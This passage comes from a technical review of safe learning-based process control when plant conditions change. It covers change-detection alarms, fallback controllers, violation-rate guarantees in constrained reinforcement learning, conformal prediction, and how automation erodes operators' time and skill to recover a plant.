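A tighter threshold detects more changes but also reacts to more noise. Holzapfel and colleagues found the original threshold too loose for practical safety, so ETSO uses

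$$\sqrt{\rho_n}\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\,\sigma(a) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\eta\right).$$

In the drifting reactor, the lag alone would exceed this threshold by about trial 320, well before the setting becomes unsafe. But the bound on false alarms no longer holds. With 50 readings at one setting on a reactor that never changes, the threshold is 0.17 bar, and noise alone would set off the alarm in about 9 percent of trials. The simulated quadcopter had far fewer resets when its path stayed at the same height, probably because simulated flights varied less than the model's noise level, which the researchers had based on the real machine.

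Noise can also hide a real change. Brunzema and colleagues tested two sudden changes with noise as large as the function's typical variation. Their alarm detected the first change reliably but the second only about half the time.

Changing $\delta_B$ has a modest effect. In one test, raising it a hundredfold, from 0.005 to 0.5, increased the average number of resets from 6.4 to 10.3, while regret stayed between 269 and 280. Regret is therefore little help in deciding how sensitive the alarm should be, and the choice should depend on how much harm a false alarm or a missed change would do.

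After a false alarm, the plant discards its data and loses some production while it learns again. If it misses a change, it keeps running on certificates that may be wrong. Frequent false alarms are therefore better than missed changes if the fallback controller is reliable and cheap to use. Engineers can also limit the losses from false alarms by having the plant switch to the fallback immediately but keep its old data until repeat measurements confirm the change. This delays learning by a few trials but avoids starting again from nothing if the alarm was false.

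### Checking a learned model during operation

An algorithm that has learned the plant's dynamics can compare them with observations many times during a run and act before the plant reaches a limit. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, did this for a quadrotor learning to fly up and down close to the floor.

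The physical model leaves out part of the vehicle's acceleration, $d(x)$, which depends on the state $x$. A Gaussian process gives a 95 percent interval for $d(x)$ at every state. The method uses these intervals to calculate a safety value $V(x)$, the smallest distance to a limit that the vehicle would have at any time after starting from $x$ if its controller used the best possible inputs and $d$ took the worst values within the intervals. States where $V(x)$ is at or above zero are safe if the intervals contain the true values of $d(x)$.

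That calculation takes seconds or minutes, so it cannot follow every new measurement. Between updates, the method calculates a *local confidence* $\lambda(x)$, the probability, given all data so far, that $d(x)$ really lies in the interval behind the safety calculation:

$$\lambda(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_+ - m}{s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_- - m}{s}\right).$$

Here $d_-$ and $d_+$ are the ends of the interval, $m$ and $s$ are the latest mean and standard deviation for $d(x)$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The learning controller may act only while $V(x) > 0$ and $\lambda(x)$ is above a chosen threshold $\lambda_0$. Otherwise a safe controller takes over and steers towards states with a higher safety value. If confidence recovers, the learning controller resumes.

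Suppose the interval runs from −1 to 1 m/s², and new measurements move the estimate to 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The confidence falls to 69 percent. If $\lambda_0$ is 80 percent, the safe controller takes over, even if every measurement fell inside the interval. A threshold close to 95 percent would trigger interventions after minor deviations, and a low one would delay them.

Fisac and colleagues proved that the safe controller keeps $V(x)$ from falling at the current state with a probability of at least $\lambda(x)$. This local guarantee does not ensure safety for the rest of the flight. A stronger result does, if the intervals are right along one complete boundary of states with equal safety value between the vehicle and the limit, even if the model is wrong elsewhere. Estimating the probability that the intervals are right along a whole boundary takes too much computation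 for many real-time uses, so the experiments used the local check.

In one flight, the vehicle had not changed, but it calculated new intervals from only ten seconds of data, and the resulting safe set was too large. The check detected the bad model as measurements approached the edges of the intervals, and the safe controller repeatedly kept the vehicle away from the floor. After 20 seconds of data, a better model let the vehicle continue.

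In another test, the researchers switched on a fan during the flight, whose effect grew stronger near the floor. The quadrotor hit the ground several times without the check, but with it the safe controller took over near the disturbed air and the quadrotor stayed out of that region. The test covered only one kind of disturbance.

The quadrotor could also escape the fan's effect by climbing, because the old model was still accurate higher up. A heavier load would change the dynamics at every height, so the safe controller would depend on a model that was wrong everywhere. The Gaussian process also assumes that $d(x)$ does not change over time, so a long history of old measurements can slow the fall in confidence after a change. For slowly changing conditions, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input, which again requires an assumption about how fast they change.

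### A fallback for every mode

ETSO's backup controller has to work after any change, including ones nobody has seen yet. Holzapfel and colleagues note that manufacturers often supply suitable controllers, or engineers can design them to tolerate a wide range of conditions with some loss of performance. They used the gains specified in the Crazyflie's firmware. Their experiments support that choice for new paths and altered attitude gains, but not for a damaged rotor or a failing battery.

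ETSO cannot test the backup controller before relying on it. The first trial after an alarm uses the backup, and that trial may fail if the change has made the backup unsafe.

A change that triggers the alarm can also disable the fallback. Suppose a reactor's fallback is to stop the feed and cool at full power. A fouled heat exchanger reduces the safety margin at the current setting and weakens the cooling that the fallback needs. A fallback that uses separate equipment, such as an independent cooling circuit, is less likely to be affected by the same fault.

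The plant's state when a change is detected also matters. The quadcopter began a new flight with its backup controller, but a reactor would have to recover from the temperature and pressure at which the last trial ended. For systems where the setting in use might fail after a change, Holzapfel and colleagues suggest GoSafe's crash prevention, which can interrupt a trial before the plant reaches a limit. However, GoSafe learns which backup works from which state by running the plant, and a change can make what it learned outdated too.

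Regular tests can show whether a fallback is getting weaker. Avery and colleagues' method for changing conditions runs the standard treatment at every other step to keep its data on that treatment current. A plant could run its fallback less often than that, on a schedule and from several starting conditions, and compare recovery times across tests. If the fallback is a person, the tests would have to include that person, since Fisac and colleagues note that handing control to a pilot is notorious for causing accidents.

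Because no test covers a mode that has not occurred, engineers can list the modes they expect, such as each approved feedstock or the loss of any one pump, and check the fallback controller against each one by simulation or a planned trial. The guarantee covers only the listed modes, so the plant needs a separate shutdown system for the rest.

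## Reinforcement learning when the dynamics change

ETSO needs a backup controller that is safe in every mode and an alarm that sounds at the first bad reading. Engineers who cannot supply both can accept a weaker guarantee. Most reinforcement learning methods for changing plants bound the total or average constraint violation over a long run, but do not certify that each step is safe.

### What a violation rate permits

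The certificates of SafeOpt and TVSafeOpt cover every step of a campaign together, with probability at least $1-\delta$. A *violation-rate guarantee* instead limits the share of steps at which the plant is past a limit:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[g_t(a_t) < 0\big] \le \alpha,$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $g_t$ is the safety function at step $t$, and the term in the sum is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If $\alpha$ is 1 percent and the run has 10,000 steps, the plant may break its limit 100 times. The formula ignores the order of the steps, so all 100 violations can come in a row. With steps of one minute, that is an hour and forty minutes past the limit. The formula also ignores severity, so a margin of −0.01 bar counts the same as one of −10 bar.

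A certificate's $\delta$ is easy to confuse with a violation rate. In 100 campaigns of 10,000 steps each, a certificate with $\delta$ = 1 percent allows violations in only about one campaign, whereas a violation rate of 1 percent allows 100 violations in every campaign.

If nothing limits how a plant may change, no algorithm can certify that the next step is safe. But an algorithm can still notice violations after they happen and become more cautious, which may be enough to meet the weaker guarantee of a low long-run share of violations.

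### A limited total amount of change

In 2020, Chandak, Jordan and colleagues proposed a method that estimates how well a new policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) would have performed in past periods, then extends that trend to forecast its future performance. The method adopts the new policy only if a statistical test shows, with high confidence, that it will do at least as well as the existing one. This assumes that performance changes smoothly. It also defines safety relative to the existing policy, which is little help if wear is already causing that policy to exceed a pressure limit.

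Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, put the limit into the problem itself. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, requires the expected total of some safety score over an episode to reach a set level. In episode $m$, policy $\pi_m$ has an expected score $V_m(\pi_m)$ and the required level is $b_m$. The violation over $M$ episodes is

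$$\left[\sum_{m=1}^{M} \big(b_m - V_m(\pi_m)\big)\right]_+,$$

where the plus sign means that a negative total counts as zero. A good episode can therefore pay for a bad one. If the required score is 8, an episode that scores 10 and another that scores 6 add up to no violation.

The rewards, safety scores and dynamics may change between episodes, as long as the sum of the changes stays within a known *variation budget*. The budget allows both slow drift and a limited number of sudden switches. The algorithm gives safety a weight, which it raises after an episode with an estimated safety shortfall and lowers after one with a surplus. It then favours actions with a high sum of reward and weighted safety score. At regular intervals it discards old data and starts again.

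This algorithm is unsuitable for a plant with hard limits for two reasons. It estimates the safety score optimistically, whereas SafeOpt uses the pessimistic end of its interval. It also returns to choosing all actions with equal probability each time it resets the policy, whereas ETSO returns to a cautious controller.

The proof also needs one of two further pieces of knowledge. Engineers must know either how much the dynamics and safety scores will change between restarts, or a margin $\gamma$ by which some policy can exceed the required score in every episode. With a finite number of states and actions and a known $\gamma$, the average violation per episode is at most proportional to

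$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\left(\frac{B}{M}\right)^{1/3},$$

where $B$ is the variation budget plus the total change in the best policy. If the plant changes a fixed amount in total, eight times as many episodes halve the bound. If it keeps drifting at a steady rate, $B$ grows with $M$ and the bound never shrinks.

The bound is also very loose. If the unstated constant and logarithmic factors are set to one, then with 100 states, 10 actions, 10 steps per episode, $B$ = 10 and $\gamma$ = 1, it falls below the largest possible violation only after about 30 billion episodes. The theorem shows that learning under these conditions is possible in principle, but the bound is too loose to predict how many violations an operator should expect.

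In 2023, Wei, Ghosh and colleagues published model-free algorithms for CMDPs that change over time. Ding and Lavaei had identified another limitation, the need to know the variation budget in advance, and suggested detecting changes instead. Much of the work from 2026 focuses on the period just after a change.

### Keeping limits while learning new conditions

A plant that alternates between two feedstocks needs a controller that can handle both. A neural network trained on the second feedstock may lose what it learned on the first, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested whether learners can avoid forgetting while staying within safety limits.

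In one simulation, a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah had to run as fast as possible without exceeding 3.21 metres per second. Every million steps, the researchers removed a leg or put it back. They compared eight algorithms, including PPO, a standard method that ignores the speed limit, and two methods that enforce it, CPO and CPPO-PID. Another method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), protects earlier skills by adding a penalty to the training loss,

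$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2,$$

where $\theta_i$ is a network weight, $\theta_i^*$ its value after an earlier task, $F_i$ its estimated importance to that task, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The researchers' own Safe EWC also subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward.

| Method | Designed for | Final reward | Forgetting | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
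| PPO | Reward only | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 |
| CPO | Safety | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 |
| CPPO-PID | Safety | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 |
| PPO with EWC | Retention | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 |
| Safe EWC | Both | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 |

Forgetting is the reward lost on returning to an earlier condition, divided by the range of rewards. The safety cost is the number of steps above the speed limit.

Coursey and colleagues conclude that keeping safety constraints is fundamentally in tension with retaining earlier skills. CPO's results fit that conclusion, since it cut the safety cost by more than 90 percent but forgot the most. The evidence for a general conflict is weaker, because CPPO-PID forgot no more than PPO did, and in a similar test with a four-legged robot, the method that forgot least was one designed for safety. Safe EWC's lower cost on HalfCheetah is uncertain, because results varied widely between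 its five runs. On the four-legged robot, Safe EWC's advantage was clear, with a cost of 312 against 801 for the next best method.

Experiments with a simulated robot arm showed a different conflict. The arm had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping a coffee mug. CPO completed 85 percent of its tasks, but its safety cost jumped when the task changed from the faucet to the button, and again when the button task came up a second time, even though the rule about the mug never changed. Safe EWC avoided these jumps but completed only 14 percent of its tasks. The low completion rate may partly explain why there were no jumps, because an arm that rarely reaches the button has fewer chances to hit the mug.

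The researchers also tried adding the safety cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. They suggest that the penalty was too weak there. But the results are the same to the last digit as those of EWC without a safety penalty, so the penalty probably had no effect. A likely reason is that the recorded cost does not depend directly on the network's weights, so adding it to the loss does not change the training updates.

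All these methods were given the exact time of each task change, and all aimed for safety on average. The jumps in cost are the most relevant result for a plant because they occurred when the learner met new conditions, which is also when operators know least about how the plant will behave.

### Forecasting the limits

If violations cluster after a change, a learner could become more cautious beforehand. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) applies this idea to simulated driving. The conditions, or *context*, include traffic density, how aggressively other cars drive, and sensor noise. They stay constant within an episode and change between episodes, and Tomashevskiy assumes that the pattern of these changes can be learned.

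The method infers the current context from the first few moves of an episode and forecasts the contexts of at least ten future episodes. It then predicts a pessimistic value for the gap to the nearest vehicle, simulates several sequences of actions, and accepts only those that keep the gap wide enough in every plausible context. If no sequence does, the car brakes and stays in its lane.

On a task where cars had to merge into traffic and the context changed after 30 percent of episodes on average, cars without a safety mechanism had a collision rate of 17.5 percent. A fixed safety rule reduced the rate to 6.7 percent, and a rule adapted to the current context reduced it to 2.7 percent. Forecasting the context reduced it only slightly further, to 2.0 percent. Allowing for errors in the forecast gave the largest relative improvement, reducing the rate to 0.2 percent. Tomashevskiy set that allowance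 by recording the errors of past forecasts and covering all but the largest.

The forecast itself therefore contributed less than knowing the present conditions and accounting for uncertainty about future ones. The size of the final improvement is also unclear, because a summary gives an average collision rate of 1.88 percent for the full method on the merging task, but none of the ten detailed results is above 0.95 percent. The approach suits batch production, where feedstock changes between batches, better than a continuous process in which a valve can fail at any moment.

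### Adjustment speed as a constraint

A forecast change is more dangerous if the learner cannot adapt to it in time. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, turns this into a numerical test. A neural network summarizes recent driving conditions as a point $\hat\kappa_t$ in an abstract space, and another network forecasts where that point will be a fixed number of steps $\Delta$ later. The distance between the two is the predicted change,

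$$A_t = \|\hat\kappa_{t+\Delta} - \hat\kappa_t\|.$$

The method compares it with a capacity $C$, calibrated from training runs. To obtain $C$, it collects the changes after which the learner brought violations back below a tolerated rate within a set time, and takes a chosen quantile of their sizes. The ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{A_t}{C}$$

is above 1 when the predicted change exceeds this capacity. (The original formula adds a tiny constant to $C$ to avoid division by zero.) The method then lowers the highest predicted risk that an action may carry:

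$$\tau_t = \tau_0 - \lambda \max(0,\, \rho_t - 1),$$

where $\tau_0$ is the normal threshold and $\lambda$ now sets how strongly the method reacts. If the predicted change is 0.8 and the capacity is 0.5, the ratio is 1.6. With a normal threshold of 0.3 and $\lambda$ = 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.18. A *shield* replaces any riskier action with the least risky one permitted, or with a conservative fallback if no action passes. The method can also penalize risky actions during training whenever the ratio is above 1.

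The capacity $C$ measures how large a change the driving software has recovered from. It does not depend on how quickly a person could take over and bring the car, or a plant, back to safety, so it would stay the same if the operators on a night shift became slower to respond.

Even as a measure of the learner, $C$ can be too high, because the calibration leaves out the changes from which the learner did not recover. Suppose it recovered from all 50 changes of size 0.2 but from only 50 of 500 changes of size 0.8. The calibration data then contain 50 values of each size, so any quantile above the median gives a capacity of 0.8, although the learner failed to recover from 90 percent of changes that size. Engineers could correct this by choosing the largest size at which the learner recovered in, say, 95 percent of all cases.

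The driving experiment used ten runs per method, and the traffic conditions had a 50% chance of changing at each step. The table gives the percentage of steps with a violation.

| Method | First 1,000 steps after a change | Worst 1,000 steps | Steps 3,000–5,000 after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.90 | 8.40 | 6.98 |
| Training penalty only | 5.60 | 4.15 | 5.98 |
| Shield only | 5.10 | 3.35 | 3.08 |
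| Both | 4.40 | 5.35 | 4.02 |

All three versions had fewer violations than the unprotected learner, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of adjustment speed. Conditions lasted two steps on average, so the first 1,000 steps after a change contained about 500 further changes. The unprotected learner had almost the same violation rate early and late, so there was no burst of violations after a change for the method to prevent. The comparison also lacks a shield with a fixed threshold, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the ratio and how much from blocking risky actions.

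### Spreading a violation budget over time

A limit on total violations lets the learner use up its whole allowance at once. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes converting the total into a limit for each step. If $B_t$ is the remaining budget and $N_t$ is the number of steps left, the simplest rule allows violations totaling at most $B_t/N_t$ at the next step. With a budget of 100 and 10,000 steps left, the first limit is 0.01. If every violation counts as 1, that limit forbids any violation at that step, even though the total budget allows 100. If violations are weighted by severity, the limit permits only small ones.

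The version tested also lowers this limit when it predicts high risk or when a similar speed ratio is above 1. In simulated driving, an unprotected learner averaged 165 violations, one with fixed constraints averaged 4.8, and the full method averaged 1.6. Their average rewards were 178, 119 and 110, respectively. Fixed constraints alone therefore produced most of the improvement in safety and most of the loss of reward.

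The software read the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so the test did not show whether it could recognize them from sensor data. The limit for each step works only if the predicted cost of an action is accurate, which is hardest to ensure just after a change.

### Holding a violation rate without a correct model

*Conformal prediction* puts error limits around the predictions of any model. In its basic form, engineers record the model's errors on calibration data that they did not use to build it. With 99 calibration errors, the 95th smallest is a limit that a new error will exceed with a probability of at most 5 percent. A poor model has large errors, so its limit is wide but still valid. The only condition is that the new case must be *exchangeable* with the calibration data, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. A drifting plant breaks this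 condition because its latest readings differ systematically from older ones.

The online form of the method replaces exchangeability with feedback. It widens its intervals after mistakes and narrows them again when predictions hold up. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, combined it with SafeOpt. Their algorithm keeps a running score $E_t$ of how far violations exceed the allowance:

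$$E_{t+1} = E_t + r\,(e_t - \bar\alpha).$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if trial $t$ broke the limit and 0 otherwise, $r$ is the update rate, and $\bar\alpha$ is a target slightly below the permitted rate $\alpha$. The score determines the number of standard deviations in the confidence interval,

$$\sqrt{\beta_t} = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1 + \min(\max(E_t, 0), 1)}{2}\right).$$

When the score is zero or below, the multiplier is zero and the algorithm uses the model's prediction with no margin. At a score of 0.95, the multiplier is 1.96. At 1 or above, it is infinite, so no new setting can pass the safety test and the plant runs only at settings in the initial safe set.

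This last rule makes the proof short. A score of 1 or more prevents further violations, so the score can never rise much above 1. Since it is also a running count of violations above the target, the count is limited too. With noise-free measurements, the violation rate over $T$ trials is at most $\alpha$ if

$$\bar\alpha = \frac{1}{T-1}\left(T\alpha - 1 - \frac{1 - E_1}{r}\right).$$

The argument uses no kernel or norm bound and, as Avery and colleagues point out, does not assume stationarity. Zhang and colleagues have a version for noisy measurements that keeps the rate below $\alpha$ with a chosen probability, if engineers know how often large noise errors occur.

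The method does not need a correct function model, but like ETSO, it still depends on a permanent fallback, because its proof assumes that the initial safe set stays safe. If warmer cooling water makes the initial setting unsafe, the algorithm responds to violations by returning to that setting, and the violations continue.

The score also shows how 100 violations in a row could arise in practice. A long safe period lowers the score, which allows many violations later, when the algorithm's model is most out of date. Suppose that $T$ is 10,000, $\alpha$ is 1 percent, $r$ is 0.2 and the score starts at zero. The target is then 0.94 percent. Each violation adds about 0.2 to the score and each safe trial subtracts about 0.002. Six violations at the start would confine the plant to the initial safe set for about 100 trials. If the first 9,900 trials are safe instead, the score falls to −18.6.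 If the plant then changes and the model's predictions are too high, 99 violations in a row can follow before the score reaches 1. The algorithm uses no safety margin for the first 94 of them.

Engineers can limit this credit by restarting the count more often. If they restart it every 1,000 trials, each block can contain at most ten violations, so at most twenty can occur in a row, ten on each side of a boundary between blocks. With these values, a block needs more than 600 trials because $\bar\alpha$ has to be positive.

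### Conformal limits after a change point

Some safety limits depend on something that nobody can measure directly. In a clinical trial, doctors may require a new drug to work nearly as well as the standard one, but they cannot observe how the same patient would have responded to the standard drug. Avery and colleagues estimate this missing outcome with basic conformal prediction and control the violation rate with the online method. Both methods can fail, so the researchers lower the online method's permitted violation rate to allow for errors in the estimate. With an overall limit of 5 percent and a 1 percent chance that the estimate is wrong, the online method must aim for about 4 percent.

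Their extension to changing conditions covers only *covariate shift*, in which the mix of cases changes but similar cases still respond in the same way, as when the trial moves to a hospital with older patients. When the method detects a change point, it pauses, observes the new patients and gives more weight to calibration data from similar ones. For gradual drift, it gives older data less weight. A plant's switch to feedstock of a different, measured composition may count as covariate shift, but wear in a heat exchanger does not, because the same feedstock and settings then produce a different result.

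The researchers tested a sudden change on synthetic data, allowing a violation rate of 10 percent. The method stayed below that rate when the weights were correct, but conformal coverage failed when the method ignored the change. The measured conditions ranged from 0 to 1 before the change and from 4 to 5 afterwards. These ranges do not overlap, so no reweighting could make the old data representative, and the low violation rate probably depended on the 100 new calibration points collected after the change. A plant would have to collect such points with its standard controller before it could resume exploring.

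### Which processes can accept a violation rate

A violation rate is a reasonable guarantee if each violation does limited damage and the plant can recover from a long run of them. Ding and Lavaei cite supply chains and energy systems, where supply has to match demand over time. A violation rate may also suit a plant that sometimes makes product slightly outside its specification, if operators can blend or rework it. They still have to check the worst sequence of violations, not just the average. If the tank for off-specification product holds 20 batches, a guarantee that permits 100 bad batches in a row is not good enough.

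For other processes, whether violations occur in a row matters more than how many there are. A pump seal might survive 100 separate minutes of overheating if it can cool in between, but not 100 consecutive minutes. For these processes, a rate guarantee is acceptable only with a rule that stops exploration after a few violations in a row and a fallback that works at that moment.

No positive violation rate is acceptable if a single violation can be irreversible. In the five-state reactor, one move from A to D leads to a runaway reaction, and thousands of earlier safe steps do not compensate for it. Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the violation rate alone is not enough for most high-risk applications, including medical ones.

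One plant can have both kinds of limit. On a reactor, engineers could let a learning algorithm miss a product purity target in 1 percent of batches, while an independent shutdown system enforces the pressure limit. They should count the two kinds of violation separately, because otherwise the algorithm could use the allowance for impure batches to exceed the pressure limit.

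## When safety depends on people being able to recover the plant

An independent shutdown system can enforce a reactor's pressure limit without human help. Many plants also rely on operators, who have to notice a fault, find its cause and act before it does harm. Whether they succeed depends on how much time they have and how much they need. Nuclear engineers routinely compare these two times, and the same comparison can serve as a safety function for the operators on duty.

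### A safety margin in minutes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, publishes guidance on IDHEAS, a method for estimating how likely operators are to fail at a task. In this guidance, the *time available* runs from the moment the control room shows a sign of the fault until action comes too late. The *time required* is what the crew needs to notice the sign, diagnose the fault, decide what to do and do it. The difference between them is a margin in minutes:

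$$h_t(x) = T_{\text{avail}}(x) - T_{\text{req},t}(x),$$

where $x$ is the state of the plant when the fault occurs and $t$ is the date. The *recoverable region* at time $t$ contains the states where $h_t(x)$ is at or above zero.

In a hypothetical reactor, $x$ is the amount of unreacted material. If the cooling pump fails at $x = 0$, the operators have 20 minutes before the reaction runs away, and each additional unit of material shortens that time by two minutes. A crew that needs 8 minutes can recover the reactor from any state up to $x = 6$. If the crew slows down and needs 12 minutes, the limit falls to $x = 4$. At $x = 5$, where the crew used to have two minutes to spare, it is now two minutes short, although no measurement of the plant has changed.

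The recoverable region can be much smaller than the region inside the equipment limits. Suppose that with the pump running, temperature and pressure stay within their limits up to $x = 9$. SafeOpt could then correctly certify operation at $x = 8$, where a pump failure would leave the crew four minutes to respond. SafeMDP's return test comes closer to what is needed, but it checks only that a safe way back exists, not whether the people on duty can find and follow it in time.

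Engineers can calculate from physics how long operators have to act. *Estimation of Operator Action Time Windows by RELAP5/MOD3.3* (Prošek, Mavko and Čepin, 2009) does this for actions that prevent core damage, using a computer simulation of a nuclear plant. The NRC notes that a simple calculation is often enough. The answer may depend on the plant's history as well as its current readings. When a pressurized water reactor loses all feedwater, its steam generators boil dry in about 1.5 hours if it has run at full power for 18 months, but in about 2 hours if it has run for only one month. A crew that needed 100 minutes would be in time only in the second case.

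### Slow crews and bad days

The time required is harder to estimate because it varies between crews and from day to day. The NRC therefore treats both times as random and calculates the probability that the crew is too late, $P_t = \Pr(T_{\text{req}} > T_{\text{avail}})$. It adds this to $P_c$, the probability that the crew makes a decisive mistake even with enough time. The table shows $P_t$ for the reactor if the time required is normally distributed with a standard deviation of two minutes.

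| State $x$ | Minutes available | Too late, if the crew needs 8 minutes on average | Too late, if it needs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | Under 0.01% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 12 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 16% | 84% |
| 6 | 8 | 50% | 98% |

If the recoverable region is calculated from the crew's average response time, the crew will be too late half the time when the plant is at the region's edge. A usable boundary has to be based on how long a slow crew takes, or how long a crew takes on a bad day.

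As a simpler check, analysts can treat the available time as adequate if it is at least twice the average crew's time. The 8-minute crew passes this test up to $x = 2$. The 12-minute crew would need 24 minutes, so it fails even at $x = 0$. The NRC limits the rule to control-room actions that follow a written procedure, and warns that for short actions the extra time may disappear once analysts count all the uncertainties. Separate NRC guidance on operator actions after a fire describes an exercise that also arrived at a factor of two, but presents that factor as an illustration, not a rule for every case.

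The probability calculation is disputed too. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, sees some merit in it but wants further research before analysts apply it widely. It objects that the calculation mixes real variation in plant conditions with uncertainty about the times. Analysts usually avoid the problem by assuming the shortest time that the plant might leave operators to act.

Acting quickly is also not enough. In IDHEAS, analysts set the probability of failure to 1 if there are too few people, the crew cannot reach the equipment it needs, or the fault has broken that equipment. If recovering the reactor takes three people and only two are on shift, the recoverable region is empty during that shift.

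### Why a running plant provides so little data

No algorithm from SafeOpt to ETSO models how quickly people can recover the plant, nor do the reinforcement learning methods for changing conditions. Tomashevskiy's adjustment-speed method covers recovery, but only of driving software.

The recovery margin $h_t$ is easy in principle to add to such an algorithm as another safety function, but it is hard to measure. SafeOpt learns about a setting by running the plant there, but nobody has to take over in an ordinary trial, so the trial doesn't measure $h_t$. A full test at $x = 5$ would require an unannounced pump failure there, which is the event everyone is trying to avoid.

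Real takeovers show how long crews take to recover the plant, but they provide few readings. If a plant has four takeovers a year and five crews, each crew contributes less than one reading a year on average, and some of its members may have left before the next. These readings may also be misleading. Operators with an hour to spare have no reason to hurry, so taking 30 minutes does not show that they need 30. Most takeovers also probably start from familiar states, so they give little idea of how long the crew would take from an unfamiliar one.

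Estimates from experienced staff introduce another error. The NRC warns that people tend to underestimate how long tasks take, especially in complex situations. Interruptions can lengthen a task by 30 to 100 percent, not counting the time spent on the interruption itself. An 8-minute recovery would then take 10.4 to 16 minutes, which moves the boundary of the recoverable region from $x = 6$ to between 4.8 and 2. The guidance recommends estimating the time of the slowest crews as well as the average, and lists fatigue, time on shift, recent training and familiarity with the situation among the reasons crews differ.

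### How an optimizer can make its operators slower

The optimizer itself can change how long operators need to recover the plant, by taking away their practice and by moving the plant to operating points they do not know. The classic account of the first effect, *Ironies of Automation* by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), describes how experienced process operators change a plant's output smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. Unused skills deteriorate, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may perform like a beginner when taking over. The expert's actions may then set the plant oscillating, making it hard to tell whether the fault or the attempted correction is the cause.

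Diagnosis suffers as well, because people retrieve knowledge less easily when they seldom use it. They also need an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it. In the hypothetical reactor, operators have less than 15 minutes once $x$ exceeds 2.5, so an operator who has not been following the plant would have to act on very little information.

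Automatic control can also shorten the time operators have to recover the plant. A controller that compensates for a developing fault keeps the readings normal, so operators may not see the trend until it is already out of control.

The second effect, unfamiliar operating points, is greatest at the edge of the certified set. If each unit of $x$ above the usual operating point adds half a minute to the crew's 8 minutes because the readings look less familiar, the boundary falls from $x = 6$ to $x = 4.8$. An algorithm designed to expand its certified set moves the plant towards states where recovery takes the operators longer and they have less time for it.

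Operators who approve each of the optimizer's recommendations, as they do at Evonik's plants, at least keep following the process. Bainbridge doubts that this preserves the skill needed to recover the plant, because people who follow advice react more slowly than people who plan their own actions, and they get no practice at working things out. An optimizer whose trials cause frequent alarms, however, could give operators plenty of practice. The plants most at risk are those where automation works best, and Bainbridge concludes that these may need the largest investment in training.

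This account is based on earlier experiments and on reasoning about skill. It does not measure how quickly plant operators become slower, so an engineer who needs a bound on that drift has to find the numbers elsewhere.

### Skill loss on a simulated plant

In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) report three experiments with a simulated waste water plant. Each experiment had 80 engineering students, none of whom had operated the plant before. They learned a start-up procedure in a two-hour session and had to perform it again two weeks later without help. In between, three groups had a half-hour refresher and a fourth had none. One refresher group practised the start-up with the manual, another took a test of the whole procedure, and the third did written exercises about it.

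The first experiment used a fixed sequence of 13 steps. The table compares the group that practised with the group that had no refresher.

| Measure | Practice, after training | Practice, two weeks later | No refresher, after training | No refresher, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up time | 100 s | 123 s | 96 s | 152 s |
| Share of possible mistakes made | 20% | 26% | 11% | 53% |
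| Purified gas produced | 329 l | 207 l | 337 l | 83 l |

If a plant crew that takes 8 minutes slowed by the same factor as the students without a refresher, it would take 12.6 minutes, and its recoverable region would end at $x = 3.7$ instead of 6. If it slowed by the practice group's factor, it would take 9.8 minutes and could still recover the reactor up to $x = 5.1$.

These factors are rough and could be too high or too low. Frank and Kluge took each student's best attempt in the first session but the first attempt two weeks later, so the figures would show some decline even if nobody had forgotten anything. But they also stopped every attempt after 180 seconds, so we can't tell how long the slowest students would have taken. The task was also a start-up that the students knew was coming, so the times don't include noticing and diagnosing a fault.

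Refreshers helped less consistently than the first experiment suggests. In the second experiment, where the right steps depended on two temperatures, the refresher groups together did not produce significantly more gas or make significantly fewer mistakes than the group that had no refresher. Across all three experiments, however, refreshers reduced mistakes, and practice reduced them more than a test did.

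The researchers caution that their results cover novices and gaps of a few weeks. Professional operators probably forget more slowly, although Frank and Kluge cite earlier work showing that job experience does not completely prevent skill loss. According to Klostermann, Conein and colleagues, little is known about what causes or slows this loss in highly automated workplaces. The experiments suggest that a crew that has run a reactor for ten years and now seldom intervenes has probably become slower, but they don't show by how much.

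### Doctors who worked with AI for a few months

Evidence about experienced professionals comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Afterwards, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

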